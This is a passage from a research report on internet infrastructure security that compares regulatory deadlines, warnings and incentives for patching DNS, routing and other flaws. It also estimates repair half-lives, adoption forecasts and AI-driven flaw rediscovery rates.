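The FCC's majority now also opposes such duties. In November 2025 the FCC rescinded a broader cybersecurity ruling from that January, which it called unlawful and ineffective, and withdrew the proposed rules that came with it. According to TechSpot, the majority preferred voluntary work by carriers and a few narrower rules. The decision was in a separate proceeding, so it did not formally end the routing proposal, but the FCC would now have to find a different legal basis and change its position to adopt it.

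The European Union has gone further on paper. Its NIS2 directive covers DNS providers and top-level domain registries of every size, as well as internet exchanges and many other organizations. The most important of these can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A detailed regulation from October 2024 requires DNS providers, registries, cloud companies and some others to apply "best practices" for DNS security and internet routing.

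The wording lets the rule cover new technology as it appears, but leaves room for argument about whether a company must sign its routes, check other networks' routes, or both. National governments had to write the directive into their own laws by 17 October 2024, but 23 of the 27 had not fully done so by late November, when the European Commission began proceedings against them. It is therefore early to look for an effect on routes or domains, and a rise in European signing since 2024 could have many other causes.

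### CISA's three-day deadline

The shortest official deadlines apply to software patches. CISA (2026) issued a directive to US federal civilian agencies on 10 June, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Agencies have three calendar days to fix systems with the most dangerous flaws, disable them or take them off the internet, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026).

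Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists the four questions that determine the deadline:

- Can outsiders reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attacker gain total control of the system?

Four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations of answers. Based on SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the three-day limit seems to apply to the five combinations with at least three yes answers. The others allow 14 days, 60 days or a wait until the system's next major upgrade.

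These questions suit an ordinary web server better than a resolver. Suppose a new flaw lets anyone crash a public DNS server, but nobody has used it yet. Only two answers are yes, because the server is exposed and the attack can be automated, but attackers gain no control of the server. The agency therefore has longer than three days, and the limit drops to three days only after CISA learns of an attack. Many of BIND's flaws cause this kind of crash or slowdown. An agency also can't simply disconnect its only resolver while it waits for a fix, because its staff would lose access to most of the internet.

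Agencies often have far more than three days after a fix is released, because the deadline is counted from the day CISA adds the flaw to its list. Security Now!'s *A SOTA State-Sponsored Campaign* (2026), a set of podcast notes, gives two examples from June. The table adds the PHP flaws from DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026) and a flaw in the web software Node.js from Rojas's *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (2026).

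| Product | Fix released | CISA's deadline | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquiti network equipment | May | Late June | More than three weeks |
| Cisco phone system | 3 June | 28 June | 25 days |
| PHP | 21 October | 29 October | 8 days |
| Node.js | 21 October | 10 November | 20 days |

In all four cases, attacks had begun before CISA set the deadline. The directive therefore mostly limits how long an agency stays exposed to known attacks. It can protect agencies before attacks begin only when a flaw meets the other three conditions, because agencies must then act even if no one has reported an attack.

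### Whether agencies obey

Nobody has yet measured compliance with the new deadlines. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) reports that agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days to adopt the system fully. The 180 days end on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date. Other contractors must comply only if their contracts require it.

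The best evidence comes from the earlier version of the scheme, which CISA introduced in 2021. It set a deadline of one week to six months for fixing each flaw on the list, with no penalty for missing it. Bitsight (2024), a company that rates organizations' security from outside, studied how quickly organizations fixed those flaws. The Record reports that about 40% of organizations other than federal civilian agencies met the deadline, and that the agencies were 63% more likely to meet it, which suggests that they did so roughly 65% of the time.

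Agencies may also have larger security teams than a typical small business, and CISA regularly scans their systems and tells them what it finds. The difference of about 25 percentage points therefore reflects the combined effect of the order and this help.

The list may help even organizations that have no duty to follow it. Bitsight found that organizations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*. But CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, and news of attacks would speed up patching even without a list. For medium-severity flaws, listing made almost no difference.

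More recent figures are worse. According to a Verizon report cited by Tenable, a security company, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Organizations were already falling behind before the surge of 2026, and they now face shorter deadlines.

An audit of another CISA order raises doubts about enforcement. In December 2024 CISA told agencies to adopt secure settings for cloud services by June 2025. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline. In February 2026, 78 still had not complied. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time.

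The audit counted an agency as non-compliant if it had missed even one mandatory setting, so some of the 78 may have applied most of them. But only ten more agencies finished in about eight months, which suggests that a deadline puts much less pressure on agencies once it has passed without consequences. A browser maker that stops trusting a certificate authority avoids this problem because its browser enforces the decision.

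### Comparing the four approaches

| | Speed where it seemed to work | Reach | Main cost | Evidence that it caused repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Weeks | Any exposed system that a scan can find, if someone can contact its operator | Scanning, and staff time to find contacts | Suggestive for time servers, weak for DNS updates |
| Discounts | Several years | Domains under one registry | The registry's lost revenue | Fairly strong, but mixed with the registry's other help |
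| Pledges | Unknown | Volunteers | Each member's own work | Weak, because careful networks are more likely to join |
| Orders | Days or months on paper, often years in practice | Organizations under the authority's control | Each organization's work, plus inspections | Moderate for federal patching, little yet for European rules |

Warnings take so little work that a modest effect can justify them. If a list of 5,000 exposed servers takes two weeks to prepare and leads to only 50 extra repairs, it may still be worthwhile if the repaired servers have many users. The same 1% improvement would be too small to justify a new law that thousands of companies have to interpret.

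The approaches also suit different repairs. A warning works best when the operator can fix the problem by changing one setting, as with the time servers. It is much less useful for RPKI or DNSSEC, because most operators who have not adopted them are making no mistake that a warning could point out. A discount gives those operators a reason to start, but it works too slowly for a flaw that attackers are already using. An order can work for either kind of repair if the authority can check who has complied and act against those who have not.

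Combining warnings, payments and government orders should therefore help. For example, a registry could warn operators about failed signatures before withdrawing their discount. A regulator could use public ROA data to find providers that need help before it fines anyone.

Better evidence would also take little extra work to collect. Researchers who warn thousands of operators can rarely reach all of them on the same day, so they could choose at random whom to contact first. If operators in the first group repaired more systems before the researchers contacted the second group, the difference would measure the effect of the warning, even if attacks were in the news at the time. It would be wrong to delay warnings about a flaw that attackers are already using just to run this test, but randomizing the order need not add any delay when staff have to work through a long list anyway.

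## Estimated repair times set against discovery speeds

Exposure is the time from when an attacker can first use a weakness until a chosen share of the affected systems is protected. A repair that takes six months is fast enough if nobody else finds the weakness for years, but much too slow if attackers have it from the first day.

Suppose a finder reports a flaw on day 0, suppliers release a fix on day 100, and half the affected systems have installed it by day 160. An attacker who finds the flaw independently on day 40 has 120 days before half the systems are patched. An attacker who learns of the flaw from the fix, and has a working attack on day 110, has 50 days.

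The estimates below are new calculations from published measurements, not published findings. Most rest on one or two cases, so they are rough.

### A half-life for installed fixes

The simplest assumption is that the same fraction of the systems still exposed receives the fix each week. The share still exposed after t weeks is then u(t) = exp(−kt), where k is the weekly rate, and the half-life is 0.693 ÷ k.

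In the time-server campaign, the number of exposed servers fell by 92% in the 13 weeks between the first scan and the last. This gives:

- k = −ln(0.08) ÷ 13 ≈ 0.19 a week
- half-life = 0.693 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 3.6 weeks
- share still exposed after two weeks = exp(−0.19 × 2) ≈ 68%

The United States had about two-thirds of the exposed servers and repaired them unusually fast. Based on country counts by Kührer and colleagues, the half-life of exposed servers was about 2.5 weeks in the United States, 5 weeks in the rest of the world and 12 weeks in Taiwan.

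A constant rate fits the campaign poorly at both the start and the end. The number of exposed servers was still at its peak three weeks after the first scan, when the formula predicts that almost half would no longer be exposed. The decline later slowed, with a half-life of about 31 weeks between late February and 20 June. The formula predicts about 5,000 exposed servers by 20 June, but 87,463 remained.

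The long tail arises because some operators repair their systems more slowly than others, so their systems make up a growing share of those still unrepaired. Suppose 92% of systems have a half-life of two weeks and the other 8% have a half-life of 31 weeks. Protecting 90% of systems then takes about nine weeks, and protecting 99% takes 93 weeks. With a constant half-life of 3.6 weeks, the same targets take 12 and 24 weeks.

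Upgrades on the Lightning Network also slowed over time. Half of the nodes running LND upgraded within 88 days of a release. If half of the remaining nodes had upgraded every 88 days, 94% would have upgraded within a year, but Kumar measured 76%. At the slower pace seen after day 88, reaching 90% would take almost two years. The Austrian resolvers of 2008 fall between these cases, with a half-life of five to six weeks over the first 19 days.

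### Protections that spread over years

Forecasts of RPKI and DNSSEC adoption usually extrapolate from past growth. Hermoso reported that 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid in February 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. If coverage kept growing at that rate, it would reach 90% after (90 − 60.3) ÷ 6 ≈ 5 years, in early 2031.

A logistic curve is S-shaped and assumes that growth slows as fewer holdouts remain. It also assumes that ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share covered, rises by the same amount every year. This value rose from 0.17 to 0.42 in one year, an increase of about 0.246 before rounding, and it is 2.20 at 90% coverage. Coverage would therefore reach 90% in (2.20 − 0.42) ÷ 0.246 ≈ 7 years, in 2033.

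The table repeats both calculations with other starting points. Its third row combines IPinfo's latest coverage figure with the slower growth of the two years before.

| What the count covers | Change used | Years to 90%, straight line | Years to 90%, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 routes, February 2026 | 54.3% to 60.3% in a year | 5 | 7 |
| All routes, September 2026 | 53.9% to 70.3% in a year | 1.2 | 1.9 |
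| All routes, September 2026 | 3.5 points a year | 6 | 10 |
| Domains with a valid DNSSEC chain, April 2025 | 1% to 5.5% in eight years | 150 | 23 |
| Users behind resolvers that check DNSSEC, May 2026 | 31% to 35% in two and a half years | 34 | 39 |

Estimated repair times for routes range from one year to ten, depending mostly on whether 2026 was a typical year. It probably wasn't, since China signed most of its routes that year. East Asia had only 31.0% coverage in February. Indonesia made a similar jump in 2025, from just over 60% to 90.6%, mainly between July and December.

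Coverage can also stall or fall. South Asia, already at 89.9%, gained only about one point in a year, and East Asia's IPv6 coverage fell by about five points. Hermoso predicted changes better than either curve by looking at who was about to act, and in March expected East Asia to improve because the Chinese and South Korean registries had made commitments.

For domains, the straight-line estimate is more than a century longer than the logistic one, because a logistic curve speeds up until it reaches half. The 2017 figure is also uncertain, and if it was 0.6% instead of 1%, the logistic estimate falls from 23 years to 18. The straight line is a better guide as long as most owners have to sign their domains by hand. If the registry for .com began to accept automated requests and a few large DNS operators signed by default, signing could spread faster than even the logistic curve predicts. The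 number of users whose resolvers check signatures has recently stopped growing, so both estimates for them may be too optimistic.

These figures alone don't measure how well routes are protected, because checking lags far behind signing. In February, 61.3% of APNIC's vantage points in the North American registry's region were behind networks that checked routes, compared with 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific.

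### Estimates for the four kinds of weakness

Suppliers can patch a flaw much faster than a normal embargo requires when it is already under attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research in which such flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after the attack was detected. By comparison, PHP's fix took 71 days from Calif's report, and the customary embargo limit is 90 days.

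| Kind of weakness | Report to released fix | Fix to half protected | Fix to 90% protected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation bug | 9 to 90 days | 4 to 13 weeks | 3 months to 2 years | Time servers, Austrian resolvers, LND nodes |
| Protocol-level weakness | About 100 days | 4 to 13 weeks | 3 months to 2 years | KeyTrap's embargo, then the same installation figures |
| Missing protection | Years, if it needs a new standard | 13 years for routes, 25 to 90 for domains | 17 to 25 years for routes, 35 or more for domains | ROAs since 2011, DNSSEC since 2010 |
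| Weakened algorithm | Years, unless a replacement exists | About 2 years for key exchange, unknown for signatures | 5 to 12 years on the web, over 20 in DNSSEC | Post-quantum key exchange, SHA-1, current deadlines |

The figures for bugs are the most reliable, although the time servers needed only a changed setting and the LND figures describe ordinary upgrades. For missing protections, the last two columns count from the year address holders or domain owners could first sign. For weakened algorithms, the 90% column gives the time until browsers or resolvers stop accepting the old algorithm. Its low end, five years, is a Cloudflare target that no one has achieved.

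The protocol-level row assumes that every supplier can patch alone and is ready on time. ISC finds protocol-level weaknesses harder to fix than ordinary bugs because the work often involves other DNS projects. *Measurement of Systemic DNS Resolver Vulnerabilities* (Li and Qiu, 2026) summarizes studies that each tested 24 to 28 DNS programs, and reports that 82% of the software was vulnerable, or about 20 to 23 programs. If each of 20 suppliers independently has a 95% chance of meeting the release date, the chance that all of them meet it is 36%. With five suppliers, it is 77%.

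### How soon somebody else finds the same flaw

Before AI could find many flaws, two studies in 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw, and got quite different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 attack programs that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016 for flaws without a public fix. It compared those flaws with ones that other people had made public. The median overlap was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, and the overlap over all 14 years was 40%. The flaws stayed usable for an average of 6.9 years.

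Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to the software's maintainers. Of 2,679 flaws, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the Chrome rediscoveries came within a month, so a second party reported roughly one in 15 serious Chrome flaws within that time.

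The encryption software OpenSSL, the only infrastructure program in the data, had a rediscovery rate of 3.5%, based on two duplicates among 57 flaws. That figure is probably too low, because OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, a flaw that two teams discovered within days of each other.

Both studies can be right. People who report bugs for money or credit tend to search the same popular programs with similar tools, while Ablon and Bogart suggest that private attack developers look for different flaws in different ways. The lower figure may better describe the risk during an embargo from a skilled attacker working alone.

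There is good reason to think AI has raised the rate since then. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, has seen several groups that use language models report the same flaw while it was under embargo. Willy Tarreau, who reads reports to the Linux kernel's security list, wrote that duplicates now come daily, which "never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

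These are maintainers' impressions, and the number of reports has also grown. Reports to Tarreau's list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. More people searching would produce more duplicates even if AI did not steer them to the same places. Bagnall also gives no time window. If a third of flaws have a second finder within 100 days, others find each flaw about 1.5 times a year on average. Ablon and Bogart measured a rate about 25 times lower in their RAND study, though for a very different set of flaws.

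Experiments give some support for a higher discovery rate. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 flaws that their company's AI had already found. The best model found 65 in four attempts. Twelve attempts divided among three inexpensive models found 70 and cost $66. A single attempt found only about 68% of what the same model found in four.

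The models were told which files to examine, which removes much of the work, and the company has an interest in showing that its approach is cheap to copy. Results also depended heavily on the programming language. The median model found 31% of the flaws in programs written in C, the language BIND is written in, and nine of the 45 flaws were not found by any model.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) is less favourable to AI. Given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. Two of six is close to the 31% for C programs, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Both predate the strongest current models, and an attacker can make many more attempts than either experiment did.

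### When the fix shows attackers where to look

Rediscovery matters less after suppliers publish a fix, because anyone can then study the fix to find the flaw. Bagnall defends coordinated releases on this basis, since language models make it easier to turn a patch into an attack. In the older data, Ablon and Bogart found that specialists who knew of a flaw took a median of 22 days to build a working attack.

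Attackers have become faster. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, cites VulnCheck figures showing that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 the year before. These medians exclude flaws with no known attacks, which are the large majority.

With a half-life of 3.6 weeks, 11% of systems would still lack the fix after 80 days, compared with 4% after 120. For nodes that upgrade as slowly as LND's, the shares would be about 53% and 46%. In both cases, the exposed share is about seven percentage points higher if attacks begin after 80 days instead of 120. For the roughly 23% of exploited flaws first attacked on or before the day of disclosure, almost every system is exposed when attacks begin.

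### Testing the three remedies

A simple model can compare a shorter embargo with faster installation. Suppose suppliers need 100 days to release a fix, operators install it on half of the remaining unpatched systems every 88 days, and attackers need 22 days to build an attack from it. Other people may find the flaw during the embargo at a steady average rate, and the model counts them all as attackers. The table gives the average number of days a system is open to attack.

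| Change | 1.5 rediscoveries a year | 12 rediscoveries a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 days | 197 days |
| Suppliers need 50 days instead of 100 | 115 days | 149 days |
| Installation half-life of 44 days instead of 88 | 69 days | 134 days |
| Both | 53 days | 85 days |

At the rediscovery rate that fits Samba, halving the installation time saves almost four times as many days as halving the embargo. At one rediscovery a month, the two savings are much closer. The model exaggerates the danger of long embargoes, because most people who rediscover a flaw report it. It also leaves out the slowest operators, and including them would make installation time matter even more.

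A shorter embargo may be hard to achieve anyway. Stanley, who coordinates reports for large open-source projects with a 90-day limit, describes their processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026).

Earlier private discovery also helps by removing flaws that attackers would otherwise hold for years. If attackers would have kept just one flaw in 20 for 6.9 years, the average that Ablon and Bogart found, the expected exposure is 126 days per flaw, about the same as in the first row of the table. But attackers tend to use a secret flaw sparingly, against chosen targets, while many groups may use a published one against everybody.

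Mosk's study is the best available test of this remedy. It compares 13 large organizations that had early access to Mythos under Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they were disclosed fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to large firms elsewhere.

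That fall may be mostly due to firms disclosing more flaws, since the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers use the same number as before, the exploited share falls by 60% even if no attacks are prevented. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not lead to more attacks. They are weaker evidence that early discovery has already reduced attacks, although some of the flaws removed in 2026 might otherwise have been used in later years. The study also doesn't measure whether users installed the fixes that firms made.

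Early access for a few firms also shifted outside researchers' attention to other companies' code. Researchers who had worked only on those few firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Smaller suppliers may therefore receive more reports without having the best tools to handle them.

Neither remedy does much for missing protections. How long it takes to add them depends on how many parties have to act, so reducing that number helps most.

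### When a few central networks are enough

A few networks can protect many others if any one of them can stop the attack, but they can do little if every network on the path has to take part. If a share p of all networks, scattered at random, has adopted a protection, the chance that at least one network on a five-network path has it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, and the chance that all five have it is p⁵.

| Share of networks with the protection | One of five is enough | All five must have it |
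|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 59% |

Route origin validation is close to the middle column, because a single network that rejects a false route also does not pass it on to the networks beyond it. BGPsec belongs in the last column.

The position of adopters in the network also helps origin validation. By one measurement, only about 5% of networks check routes themselves. If these were placed at random, they would stop about 23% of false routes on five-network paths. But in 2022, validation already cut the spread of invalid routes by between one half and two-thirds, because the largest carriers were among the networks that checked. The forecast that a few well-placed networks using ASPA could greatly limit route leaks relies on the same effect.

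Central networks help much less when traffic doesn't pass through them, as some Telegram users found in the leak of June 2026. Once a packet has left the network it came from, a central carrier usually can't tell whether its source address is forged, so filters against forged addresses have to be near the sender.

How much DNSSEC protection a company can provide depends more on how many customers it has than on its position in the network. A large resolver protects only its own users, and a large DNS operator can sign only the domains it runs.

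Installation also depends partly on central platforms, such as Umbrel, that package software for many operators. By Kumar's count, 17% of LND upgrades since June 2025 took place within 48 hours of such a platform publishing a new version, although those periods made up only 4.4% of the time. Upgrades were about four times as frequent in those periods as on average. If these platforms shipped security fixes sooner, they could shorten exposure for thousands of small operators, including many who never read an advisory.
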